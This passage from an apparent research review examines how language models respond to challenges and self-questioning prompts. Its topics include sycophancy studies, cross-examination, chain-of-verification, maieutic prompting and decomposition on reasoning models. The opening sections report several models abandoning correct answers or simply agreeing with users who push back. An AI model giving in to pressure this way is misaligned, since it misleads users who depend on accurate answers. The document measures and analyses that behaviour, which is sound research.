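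Many models from 2025 and 2026 still abandon right answers when challenged, but they differ widely. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 difficult mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Their counts are enough to calculate a and b.

| Challenge and model | p | a | b | b/a | b/a needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
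| "Are you sure?" | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 19.1 | 5.5 | +2.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54.1% | 9.0% | 0.2 | 2.0 | −33.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 6.9% | 14.5% | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 | 0.6 | +3.0 points |
| "You are wrong!" | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 4.3 | 5.5 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 16.4% | 0.7 | 2.0 | −9.5 points |
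| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 71.0% | 15.9% | 0.2 | 1.9 | −41.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 19.2% | 14.2% | 0.7 | 0.6 | +2.0 points |

When told "You are wrong!", Gemini corrected wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because most of its original answers were right. Llama 4 Scout was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one, yet its accuracy rose because most of its original answers were wrong. A rise in accuracy after a challenge therefore does not by itself show good judgment.

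The gains in the table are also small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's 2.5-point gain comes from seven answers that went from wrong to right and two that went from right to wrong, and nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18 percent of the time. The losses of 33 and 41 points are far too large to be due to chance.

A model may also change its answer simply because someone asks again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) controlled for this by replaying each conversation without the user's challenge and subtracting the changes that occurred anyway. Eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly in each of 240 short moral stories. The stories have no answer key, so this part of the experiment measures how easily a model changes its verdict, not how often it is right.

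Models that changed their verdicts under one kind of pressure often kept them under another. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opinion. Neither changed Claude Opus 5's rate. Pressure had the most effect on stories where a model's own verdict varied between attempts. The mild challenge's effect was 36.5 points larger on those stories than on stories where the verdict never varied.

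Models also still change right answers when shown an argument for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until each of seven models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then showed it a short argument for a wrong option, without claiming that the user disagreed. The share of right answers that changed ranged from 17.5 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a much older model. GPT-5.1 changed 23.4 percent, or 30.4 percent when the prompt attributed the argument to GPT-5.1 itself.

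Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, and Huang and Zhang ran most of their models without visible reasoning. Neither experiment shows how these models behave when they work through a problem at length before replying.

Small models can do especially badly under pushback. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned about 42 and 43 percent of their right answers and corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback would raise accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

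Comparisons between such studies need care, because details of a prompt can change the results. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined an existing test of sycophancy with three small open models. Adding a specific answer to the user's objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's view by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. A version of Russell's objection to leading questions applies here, since the user supplies the answer as well as the doubt. Moving an instruction about the reply's format from the objection to the original question also made one model give in more often and another less often.

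### Questions from an examiner

Questions about particular facts give a model more information than a challenge does. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the cross-examination of witnesses in court. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second, the examiner, asks questions about it and may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before deciding whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles, given different prompts.

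In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. The examiner then rejects the original claim.

Cohen and colleagues compared cross-examination with asking the model a single yes-or-no question about whether it was sure. GPT-3 answered 74.2 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. With GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, the published results imply roughly the following for every 1,000 answers.

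| Method | Wrong answers flagged, out of 258 | Right answers flagged, out of 742 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 51 | 13 |
| One cross-examination | 167 | 38 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 186 | 38 |

Cross-examining the model exposed more than three times as many errors as asking the bare question. GPT-3 was both the examiner and the model being examined, so the difference cannot be due to the examiner knowing more.

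The method only detects errors, so the table gives no value for b. Suppose GPT-3 answered the flagged questions again after the majority vote and got all 38 of the previously right ones wrong. Its accuracy would still rise if it corrected more than 38 of the 186 wrong answers, about one in five. A user could also discard the flagged answers, which would leave 776, about 91 percent of them right.

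An examination takes six or seven questions on average, and a majority vote over three examinations triples that. Cohen and colleagues credit much of the benefit to the follow-up questions, but their comparison is doubtful because it sets a version without follow-ups against the majority vote of three full examinations. Those three differ only because the examiner generates its follow-ups with some randomness, so without follow-ups they would all give the same answer and voting would have no effect. Removing the follow-ups from a single examination lowered GPT-3's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Voting probably accounts for most of the larger gap between the version without follow-ups and the majority vote.

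Cross-examination fails when a model's mistakes are consistent with each other. In one examination, the model first stated that an octahedron has eight vertices. It gave the same number under questioning, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. (An octahedron has six vertices and eight faces.) Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found wrong intermediate answers in about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim.

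Repetition of this kind is more likely when the model can see its first answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore had a model answer checking questions without its draft in view. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
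3. It answers those questions, in the stricter versions without seeing the draft.
4. It compares the results with the draft and writes a final answer.

A draft list of politicians born in New York might include Hillary Clinton. The model then generates the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B with questions of this kind. The share of listed names that were correct rose from 17 to 29 percent when the model planned and answered the checking questions in one pass, with the draft in its context. It rose to 36 percent when the model answered them in a separate step without the draft. This suggests that hiding the draft helps, although a third version, which put each question in its own prompt, reached only 32 percent.

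The improvement came from removing names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, or 77 percent, while the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, or 36 percent. Deleting names improves accuracy more easily than replacing them, because the share of correct names rises whenever the method removes a larger fraction of the wrong names than of the correct ones. A user who needs a complete list may still prefer the longer draft.

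On MultiSpanQA, where each question has several short answers, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 40 to 50 percent when it answered each checking question in a separate prompt. The share of the correct answers that it found also rose, from 38 to 46 percent, so the method added correct answers as well as removing mistakes. The method requires a draft, a plan, an answer to every checking question and a final revision, although the model can answer the checking questions in parallel.

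### Can questions add anything the model did not already have?

There is a theoretical argument that questioning alone cannot improve a model's grasp of the evidence. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, considers a model that receives some evidence E, such as passages about a scientific claim, and writes a first answer O₀. Further questioning produces O₁, O₂ and so on. Mutual information, written I(E; O), measures how much an answer reveals about the evidence. If each answer depends only on the one before, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

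I(E; O₀) ≥ I(E; O₁) ≥ I(E; O₂) ≥ …

In the same way, a summary of a summary cannot restore a detail that the first summary left out, except by a guess.

Shin's version of the theorem assumes that the same model works at every step, the evidence appears only once, each step depends only on the previous output, and the procedure combines the participants' answers symmetrically. It therefore doesn't cover self-consistency, which uses independent answers, or any procedure that shows the model the evidence again.

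The theorem also does not cover many ordinary conversations. A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation at each turn, including any passage the user pasted in at the start, so its second answer does not depend only on its first. Shin suggests that the theorem may extend to chain-of-thought prompting and self-critique, but that holds only if the model no longer has access to the evidence.

The theorem also limits information, not accuracy. The $80 sale price and 20 percent discount already determine the shirt's original price, so calculating it adds no information in this technical sense, but it still corrects a wrong answer. Shin accepts that debate can help accuracy and claims only that it can weaken the connection between an answer and its evidence.

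Shin splits an answer into claims and scores each by how well a passage of the evidence supports it. On 300 scientific claims, one debate procedure kept 88 percent of the accuracy of the baseline, which was answers without debate, but its support score was 43 percent lower. The support score for a version of Chang's SocraSynth was 39 percent lower. A majority vote's support score was only 1.7 percent of the baseline, but this is a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning, since a vote leaves almost no text to compare with the evidence.

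Another reply to the closed-system argument is that a model can draw on the information about the world that training stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, as well as on the evidence in the prompt. Questioning cannot reveal more than the weights and the prompt contain, but the first answer may use only a small part of that information. The Hera example fits this reply, because the examinee could name Hymenaeus once the examiner asked directly.

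Huang and Zhang ran a similar test with arithmetic, giving models a small program that updates two counters over several rounds and asking whether one counter ended above a threshold. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation in 15 percent of its second replies. The researchers tried six follow-ups, which were polite challenges or opposing opinions, and four of them raised that share to between 70 and 91 percent. About 85 to 94 percent of the replies with calculations ended on the right answer. The user had supplied no useful information, so the model must have corrected itself by doing the calculation it had skipped.

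After a mild challenge, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers at a rate 65 percentage points higher than right ones. With that gap, a model that starts at 90 percent accuracy becomes more accurate only if it gives up less than about 8 percent of its right answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded differently to the same problems. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it switched sides in 98 percent of the replies that showed no calculation. Overall, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A challenge can therefore lead one model to use an ability it had not been using and another merely to agree with the user. A user who cannot tell which will happen is safer asking for the calculation than asking whether the model is sure.

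Written calculations can make a model more likely to keep a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with full derivations, some correct and some with a deliberate error. A correct derivation made the model much less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, but a faulty one also made it less likely to abandon a wrong answer when a user disputed it. The model still corrected the faulty derivation in 57 percent of replies to one dispute and 38 percent of replies to another.

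### Bringing in outside evidence

Questioning a model cannot supply facts that are missing from both its training and the prompt, such as what a particular shop charged last week. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for chain-of-verification in engineering, where answers depend on detailed and frequently updated information. Without outside data, the method may confirm a mistake. The paper proposes retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

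A reliable outside signal can be valuable. The answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiment protected every right answer, which the models could not do by themselves. A programmer can get a similar signal by running tests on a model's code and asking the model about the failures. Tests are less reliable than an answer key, because code can pass them and still be wrong, but they give the programmer a reason to leave code that passes alone.

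In Shin's alternative to debate, one model drafts an answer, a second asks about claims that seem weakly supported, and a third rereads the evidence to settle each question. The second model must link every question to at least one relevant passage. The resulting answers reached 98 percent of the support score of answers produced without debate. The procedure avoided the damage that debate had done, but on this measure it was no better than asking once, which takes much less computation.

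*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. In this pipeline, the model first proposes an answer (the thesis), then comments on whether that answer is correct and why (the antithesis), and finally chooses an answer based on both (the synthesis). The antithesis does not have to disagree, so the model can confirm a right answer.

Candussio tested a three-response pipeline with several families of models on multiple-choice questions that require facts from more than one passage. The pipeline did significantly better than the models' ordinary answers and consistently better than chain-of-thought prompting alone. At every step, the model had passages already known to be relevant, so this was not a closed system in Shin's sense. A real search may miss such passages or return misleading ones. Because the pipeline uses three responses, its gain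 over a single answer doesn't show that it would beat a vote among three independent answers written with the same passages.

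## Does a model answer better when it puts questions to itself?

In 2022 and 2023, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered more accurately when a program had them ask and answer their own questions before replying. Reasoning models have gained much less from such prompts, and some of the older prompts make them less accurate. A newer method, which has the model invent and solve an easier related problem first, has produced a small gain.

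### Maieutic prompting

GPT-3 often contradicted itself. For example, it answered "true" both when told that one comes before zero and when told that one comes after zero. In chain-of-thought prompting, the answer depends on a single explanation, so a bad explanation can easily lead to a bad answer. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) instead collected many explanations, expecting some to be wrong, and chose the answer most consistent with GPT-3's other answers.

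Their method judges whether a statement is true or false, in five steps:

1. The model explains why the statement would be true and, separately, why it would be false. For example, the prompt "War cannot have a tie? True, because" led GPT-3 to write that a war always has a victor and a loser.
2. The program asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. The negation can be the same sentence with "It is wrong to say that" in front. An explanation passes if the model accepts one version and rejects the other. Jung and colleagues call such an explanation "logically integral".
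3. If an explanation fails, the program treats it as a new statement and returns to step 1, so the explanations form a tree. A branch stops growing when it reaches an explanation that passes, or after two levels. The program then removes any branch that ends in a failure.
4. The program turns the tree into a list of constraints, each with a weight.
5. A solver, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, labels every statement true or false so that the constraints it satisfies have the largest possible total weight. This is the weighted maximum satisfiability problem, or weighted MAX-SAT.

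The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix has the test in step 3 the wrong way round, and extends the branches that pass.

The constraints are of two kinds. A belief constraint applies to each statement at the end of a branch, and requires the solver to agree with the model about it. Its weight is

w(E) = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

p(true | E) is the probability that the model answers "true" to explanation E, and p(true | not E) is the same probability for the negation. If they are 95 and 5 percent, the weight is 0.9. The weight is negative when the model rejects E, so the solver presumably uses its absolute value.

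A consistency constraint connects an explanation to the statement above it. An explanation of why statement Q is true implies Q, and an explanation of why Q is false implies the opposite. The weight is

w(E, Q, A) = p(E | Q, A) / [p(E | Q, A) + p(E | Q, not A)]

where p(E | Q, A) is the probability that the model writes E when the prompt gives A as the answer to Q. If the model is four times as likely to write an explanation after "False, because" as after "True, because", the weight is 0.8.

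A small tree shows how the solver uses these weights. The tree and all its numbers are invented. Statement Q is that a price cut by 20 percent and then raised by 20 percent ends where it started. The model produces four explanations:

- T, for why Q is true: "Equal percentages cancel out." The model accepts both T and its negation, so the program extends this branch.
- F, for why Q is false: "The 20 percent rise applies to a lower price." F passes.
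- T1, for why T is true: "Taking away 20 and adding 20 changes nothing." T1 passes.
- T2, for why T is false: "A fifth of 80 is less than a fifth of 100." T2 passes.

The solver cannot satisfy every constraint, because T1 implies that T is true and T2 implies that T is false. Five statements can be labelled true or false in 32 ways, and the table shows the best labelling for each answer to Q. In both, F and T2 are true, and T and T1 are false.

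| Constraint | Weight | Satisfied if Q is false | Satisfied if Q is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is true | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| T1 is true | 0.5 | No | No |
| T2 is true | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| If T, then Q | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| If F, then not Q | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| If T1, then T | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| If T2, then not T | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Total weight satisfied | | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The method therefore answers "false", which is right because a $100 shirt falls to $80 and then rises to $96. It reaches that answer by rejecting T1, which is true. The mistake is in the step from T1 to T, but the solver rejected T1 because doing so carried the smallest penalty. The method can therefore answer correctly and still label the explanations incorrectly. The model's direct answer to Q also has no effect, since only the ends of the branches have belief constraints.

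The solver offers a kind of answer to Vlastos's problem of which belief to reject after a contradiction, by rejecting whatever the model is least confident in. This works only if the model tends to be more confident in true beliefs than in false ones. If a model is confident in a popular mistake and explains it consistently, the solver will keep the mistake, just as cross-examination missed the error about the octahedron.

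Jung and colleagues come closer to Plato's maieutics than Chang did, because they test what their questioning brings out. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, therefore lists their method under logical consistency. Its example of inconsistency is a model that accepts that a material is iron but denies that it is metal.

### How much of the gain came from the questions?

Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false statements. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 contain common-sense statements written to mislead a model, and CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things. The table shows percentage accuracy on the development sets, which the researchers also used to choose their settings.

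| Prompt | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

Maieutic prompting did about as well on separate test questions, with 75.0, 68.3 and 85.3 percent, so tuning does not explain its high scores. On CREAK, the strongest rival prompt, which had GPT-3 write down relevant knowledge before answering, reached 75.4 percent.

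Maieutic prompting generates up to 18 explanations and self-consistency 20, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. But maieutic prompting can also require another 36 true-or-false checks, which makes the comparison less fair in total work.

Jung and colleagues also scored the method on pairs of similar statements with opposite answers, such as "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". They report that its lead widens substantially on such pairs, which is true of its lead over models that other researchers had trained for these tasks, but not of its lead over other prompts. On Com2Sense, its lead over the best trained model grew from 3.7 points on single statements to 17.4 on pairs. On CREAK, its lead over self-consistency prompting shrank from 14.7 points to 12.6.

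The best version of the method replaces the consistency formula with a verifier. The verifier is RoBERTa, a small language model trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled. It classifies whether any statement in the tree implies or contradicts any other, and each classification has a weight of 1. It can therefore compare explanations on different branches, which the formula cannot do. The next table shows the results on Com2Sense when Jung and colleagues changed the verifier or another part of the system.

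| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 explains without a given answer | 68.4% |
| Consistency formula in place of the verifier | 65.6% |
| One explanation for each answer at the first level, not three | 62.4% |
| One level of explanations, not two | 61.3% |
| Three levels of explanations | 72.4% |

Without the verifier, the method's lead over self-consistency falls from 11.1 points to 4.2, which is about 17 more right answers on 402 questions. GPT-3 questioning itself therefore scores closer to 65.6 percent than to 72.5, and even 65.6 depends on the solver. The abstract's description of the method as "fully unsupervised" is accurate for the version with the formula, but the verifier relies on labelled sentences.

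The method did no better than self-consistency when it used only one level of explanations. The extra accuracy came from explaining the doubtful explanations, which is the most Socratic part of the procedure. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower when GPT-3 explained first and chose a side afterwards than when it argued for each answer in turn.

Maieutic prompting works only on statements that are either true or false, which limits its use. Jung and colleagues suggest turning each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, but they did not test this. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, maieutic prompting scored 60.7 percent and chain-of-thought prompting 58.2. When GPT-3 first split each question into two or three smaller ones, the scores were 61.4 and 57.9, so splitting made almost no difference.

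### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Decomposition, or splitting a question into smaller ones, is the more common way to have a model question itself. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists the sub-problems and solves them in order, using earlier answers in later steps. In plan-and-solve prompting, it writes a plan and then follows it. For the shirt problem, a model might first ask what share of the old price the customer pays, and then ask what price $80 is 80 percent of.

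Both methods depend heavily on the first step. *Reason from Future* (2025) notes that in least-to-most prompting, the model chooses its sub-problems before it has any intermediate results and never changes them, so they may be wrong or incomplete. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, after a wrong plan, each step can follow sensibly from the last while the whole solution goes in the wrong direction.

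Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Socratic Questioning*, tried to avoid this by letting the model ask new questions as it went along. Their procedure is recursive, meaning that it applies to each sub-question in the same way as to the original:

1. The model answers the question and rates its confidence as high, middle or low.
2. If its confidence is high, the answer stands.
3. If not, the model writes simpler sub-questions and applies the procedure to each.
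4. It rewrites each sub-question and its answer as a statement, called a hint.
5. It tries the question again with the hints, and may then ask more sub-questions.

Two limits keep this from going on forever. One caps the number of turns, or times the model may attempt a question, and the other caps the depth, or number of levels of sub-questions. When the model reaches either limit, it must answer regardless of its confidence.

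ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice physics question about why a heavy rock in free fall does not accelerate faster than a light one. With chain-of-thought prompting, it chose the wrong option, that gravity pulls equally hard on both. With recursive questioning, it first collected hints, including the formula for gravitational force and the fact that mass does not affect acceleration in free fall. The formula shows that gravity pulls harder on the heavier rock, so ChatGPT rejected the equal-pull option and correctly chose the one about the ratio of force to mass.

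Xu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on MATH (competition mathematics), on physics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and on LogiQA (logical reasoning). The table shows percentage accuracy, with averages recalculated from each row.

| Method | MATH | Physics | Chemistry | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.00 | 65.11 | 53.20 | 54.67 | 45.00 |
| Chain-of-thought | 7.33 | 67.66 | 57.14 | 48.33 | 45.12 |
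| Self-consistency | 7.00 | 68.51 | 59.33 | 49.00 | 45.96 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 0.00 | 40.00 | 26.60 | 22.22 | 22.21 |
| Recursive, up to 2 turns | 7.67 | 71.49 | 63.55 | 59.33 | 50.51 |
| Recursive, up to 3 turns | 11.67 | 69.36 | 63.55 | 58.00 | 50.65 |

In Tree-of-Thought, the model proposes several possible next steps at each stage and continues with the most promising ones. Its published average is 29.46, but its four scores average 22.2. Omitting MATH would give 29.6, so the published figure may come from a similar mistake. The low scores are a larger problem. Tree-of-Thought scored about 25 percent in chemistry and LogiQA, which is what random guessing among four options would give. Something probably went wrong with the way Xu and colleagues ran it, so outscoring it is weak evidence for another method.

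Self-consistency is the better comparison because it also calls the model many times. It used 20 calls to ChatGPT per question, while recursive questioning averaged 9.2 with two turns and 18.7 with three. Recursive questioning was still 4.6 to 4.7 points more accurate on average, so the gain does not come simply from making more calls.

The published gains on the individual tests are slightly inflated because each uses the better of the two recursive versions. Of the 300 MATH problems, ChatGPT solved 35 with three turns, 23 with two turns and 22 with chain-of-thought prompting. In physics, the two-turn version answered seven more of the 235 questions correctly than self-consistency did.

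Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose accuracy rose from 80.2 to 85.7 percent in chemistry and from 70.3 to 75.3 percent on LogiQA. For GPT-4, they compared the method only with chain-of-thought prompting, which takes a single call, so extra computation could account for some of the gain.

It is also unclear how much the questions contributed. The hints about the falling rocks are general facts, and ChatGPT might have produced them just as well if asked to list what was relevant. The prompts also included five worked examples with good sub-questions that the researchers had written by hand, so some of the skill in choosing what to ask may have come from the researchers.

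### When more questions make the answer worse

On MATH, accuracy rose when Xu and colleagues allowed more turns but fell when they allowed more depth. On their easier tests, physics and LogiQA, two turns gave better results than three.

In one physics question, ChatGPT had to choose whether sound travels slightly faster on a cold day, a hot day, a day with steady temperature or none of these. After two turns, it had the hint that sound travels faster at higher temperatures, and it correctly chose the hot day with medium confidence. Because its confidence was not high, a third turn followed, which added facts about humidity, density and elasticity. ChatGPT then switched to "none of these".

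Extra depth caused a different mistake. The question was what happens to the angular momentum of a spinning system that contracts while no outside force twists it. Angular momentum stays the same, and an early hint that it is conserved was enough to answer. At a deeper level, ChatGPT asked how angular momentum relates to rotational speed in general and answered that they are proportional, which is true only if the system keeps its shape. ChatGPT then applied this rule to the contracting system and said that its angular momentum increases.

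Hiding the draft helped in chain-of-verification, but here separating the sub-question from the original question did harm, because the sub-answer needed a detail found only in the original question. The answers to many questions about a physical system depend on context, unlike the answer to a question about someone's birthplace.

The procedure also depends on the model accurately rating its confidence. Xu and colleagues admit that ChatGPT was overconfident and therefore raised few sub-questions. Their example prompts were meant to discourage this by reserving a confidence rating of "high" for correct answers with supporting hints, "middle" for correct answers without hints and "low" for wrong answers. At least two examples break this rule by marking a correct answer "low", which should have made ChatGPT less confident, if anything.

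Their counts are hard to reconcile with that admission. ChatGPT used an average of 3.28 hints on questions it got right and 3.68 on those it got wrong, which is not low unless the counts omit questions it answered immediately. The averages are also close, so the amount of questioning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

Sub-questions can help more when they bring in new information. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions about a photograph for a separate image model to answer. When the task was to explain why some children were wearing hats, ChatGPT wrote a question about the weather in the picture. The image model answered that it was cold, and ChatGPT gave "warmth" as the explanation. On three sets of questions about images, this method scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher than a method that used a general caption. By a looser measure that accepts synonyms, the image model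 alone did better on one of the three sets.

### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Reasoning models already put some questions to themselves. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) links the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to more questions and answers within the reasoning text. In the same analysis, asking questions had no significant separate association with accuracy, while verification had a small positive one. These correlations do not show what adding or removing questions would do.

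Two experiments from 2026 tested decomposition on strong models. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question from memory in three ways: directly, with all the sub-questions in one prompt, and one sub-question at a time. The table shows simple averages over the six sets of questions for six of the nine models.

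| Model | Accuracy when answering directly | Change with all sub-questions together | Change with one sub-question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 points | +14.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 points | +12.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
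| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to split such questions on their own. The design supports this reading because a person had checked every set of sub-questions, so the losses cannot come from bad sub-questions. A model that had to write its own sub-questions could also make mistakes in writing them. When the models answered one sub-question at a time, they could not see the original question or the other steps, which may explain why the strongest ones did worse that way.

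The large gains for the smaller models should be discounted somewhat. The models wrote no steps when they answered directly, so part of the improvement may be the familiar benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. The prompts with all the sub-questions also included a few worked examples, which the direct prompts lacked.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested prompts that make the model devise its own intermediate steps. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, at high reasoning effort and tried every method 20 times on each of 100 hard problems from the mathematics benchmark BeyondAIME.

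| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 69.8% |
| Solve a similar problem first, in the same prompt | 58.6% |
| Plan-and-solve | 60.7% |
| Least-to-most | 64.2% |
| Majority vote of three answers | 70.0% |
| Stepping-stone question | 72.8% |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 73.2% |

All three older prompts lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 to 11.2 points. One possible reason is that an early plan keeps the model on an approach it might otherwise have abandoned.

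Hu and colleagues devised the stepping-stone method. The model writes an easier problem related to the target, such as a special case, and solves it in a separate call. The program then puts the easier problem and its solution in front of the target problem. Each call allows the model to reason at full length, which may be why this method helped where the older prompts did harm. The 3-point gain is unlikely to result from variation between runs, but 100 problems are a small sample. Revising the answer did slightly better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark, found less benefit from revision, reporting only marginal gains from adding self-correction to reasoning models.

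The stepping stones varied widely around the average of 3 points, and some lowered the model's chance of solving the target. On three mathematics benchmarks, the best stones raised the success rate by an average of 13 percent, and they also helped models other than the one that had written them. But to find the best stones, the researchers had to try each one repeatedly and check the results against the correct answers, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Hu and colleagues therefore used the scores as training data, and models trained on them wrote noticeably better stepping stones. Ordinary training for reasoning seems to leave a model's ability to ask useful questions underdeveloped.

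Neither experiment tested maieutic prompting or Xu and colleagues' recursive method, so it is still unclear how those would affect a reasoning model. The losses from least-to-most prompting are a reason to doubt that they would help, although the recursive method at least allows the questions to change along the way.

### Asking a model to think more

Many Socratic prompts only encourage the model to think further, without giving it specific sub-questions. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tested such prompts on Resonance-8B, a small model they had trained to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. One prompt told the model to work "carefully and at length" and consider the plausible reaction pathways before committing. Another told it to consider at least two possible products and check whether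 any earlier inference could be wrong. A third told it instead to commit to its first well-supported conclusion.

None of the three prompts raised accuracy at any of the three stages of training, and most lowered it by up to about one percentage point. The prompts did change how the model wrote. At the first stage, the request to think more lengthened its reasoning from an average of 488 tokens to 651. The request for alternatives made phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" about 2.4 times as frequent.

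The model's training probably accounts for this. Resonance-8B started as Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning contained such phrases every time. Aneesh and colleagues then trained it on 40,000 explanations by a larger model, Kimi K3, which had seen the correct product before writing and so had little to reconsider. Only 11 percent of those explanations contained such phrases, and after this training Resonance-8B used them in 13 percent of its reasoning. The result is good evidence that a prompt cannot restore a habit of checking that training has removed, but weaker evidence about large general models, which the researchers did not test with these prompts.

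Limited evidence suggests that asking a general reasoning model to think more can improve or worsen its answers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling such models to "think hard" because they may otherwise stop too soon. In its example, ChatGPT miscounted a list of references after less than five seconds, then counted correctly in a new conversation after about 400. This single example is weak evidence, especially since ChatGPT thought longer the second time without being asked. The guide also cites research in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on cognitive psychology tasks.

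One experiment suggests that the wording of these prompts may matter so little because different wordings can activate the same feature, a pattern of activity inside the model. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features that become more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one that also responded to prompts such as "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think". Some of these prompts activated it more strongly than the usual step-by-step request, but accuracy on GSM8K was similar with all of them.

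Artificially activating the feature at the start of a reply, without asking for any steps, raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, close to the 79.3 percent it reached with chain-of-thought prompting. The feature was less active after a prompt that asked for words like "First" and "Therefore" but forbade any calculation than after a plain question. When the researchers suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B during chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, although the replies were no shorter.

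These results suggest that many prompts have the same effect of getting a model to work through the problem instead of answering immediately. Once a model is doing this, another prompt helps less. Activating the feature on top of chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 4.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which was already at 96.1 percent. A reasoning model works through problems without being prompted to, which would explain why it gains so little from general encouragement.

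The explanation has gaps. The comparison of wordings tested one small model on one set of arithmetic problems, and its prompts were instructions to reason, not Socratic questions. The wider study tested six models, but none ran as a reasoning model, because the researchers switched off that mode in the Qwen models. A question that names something specific to check, like the one about 20 percent off $96, also tells the model what to check as well as signaling it to start reasoning.

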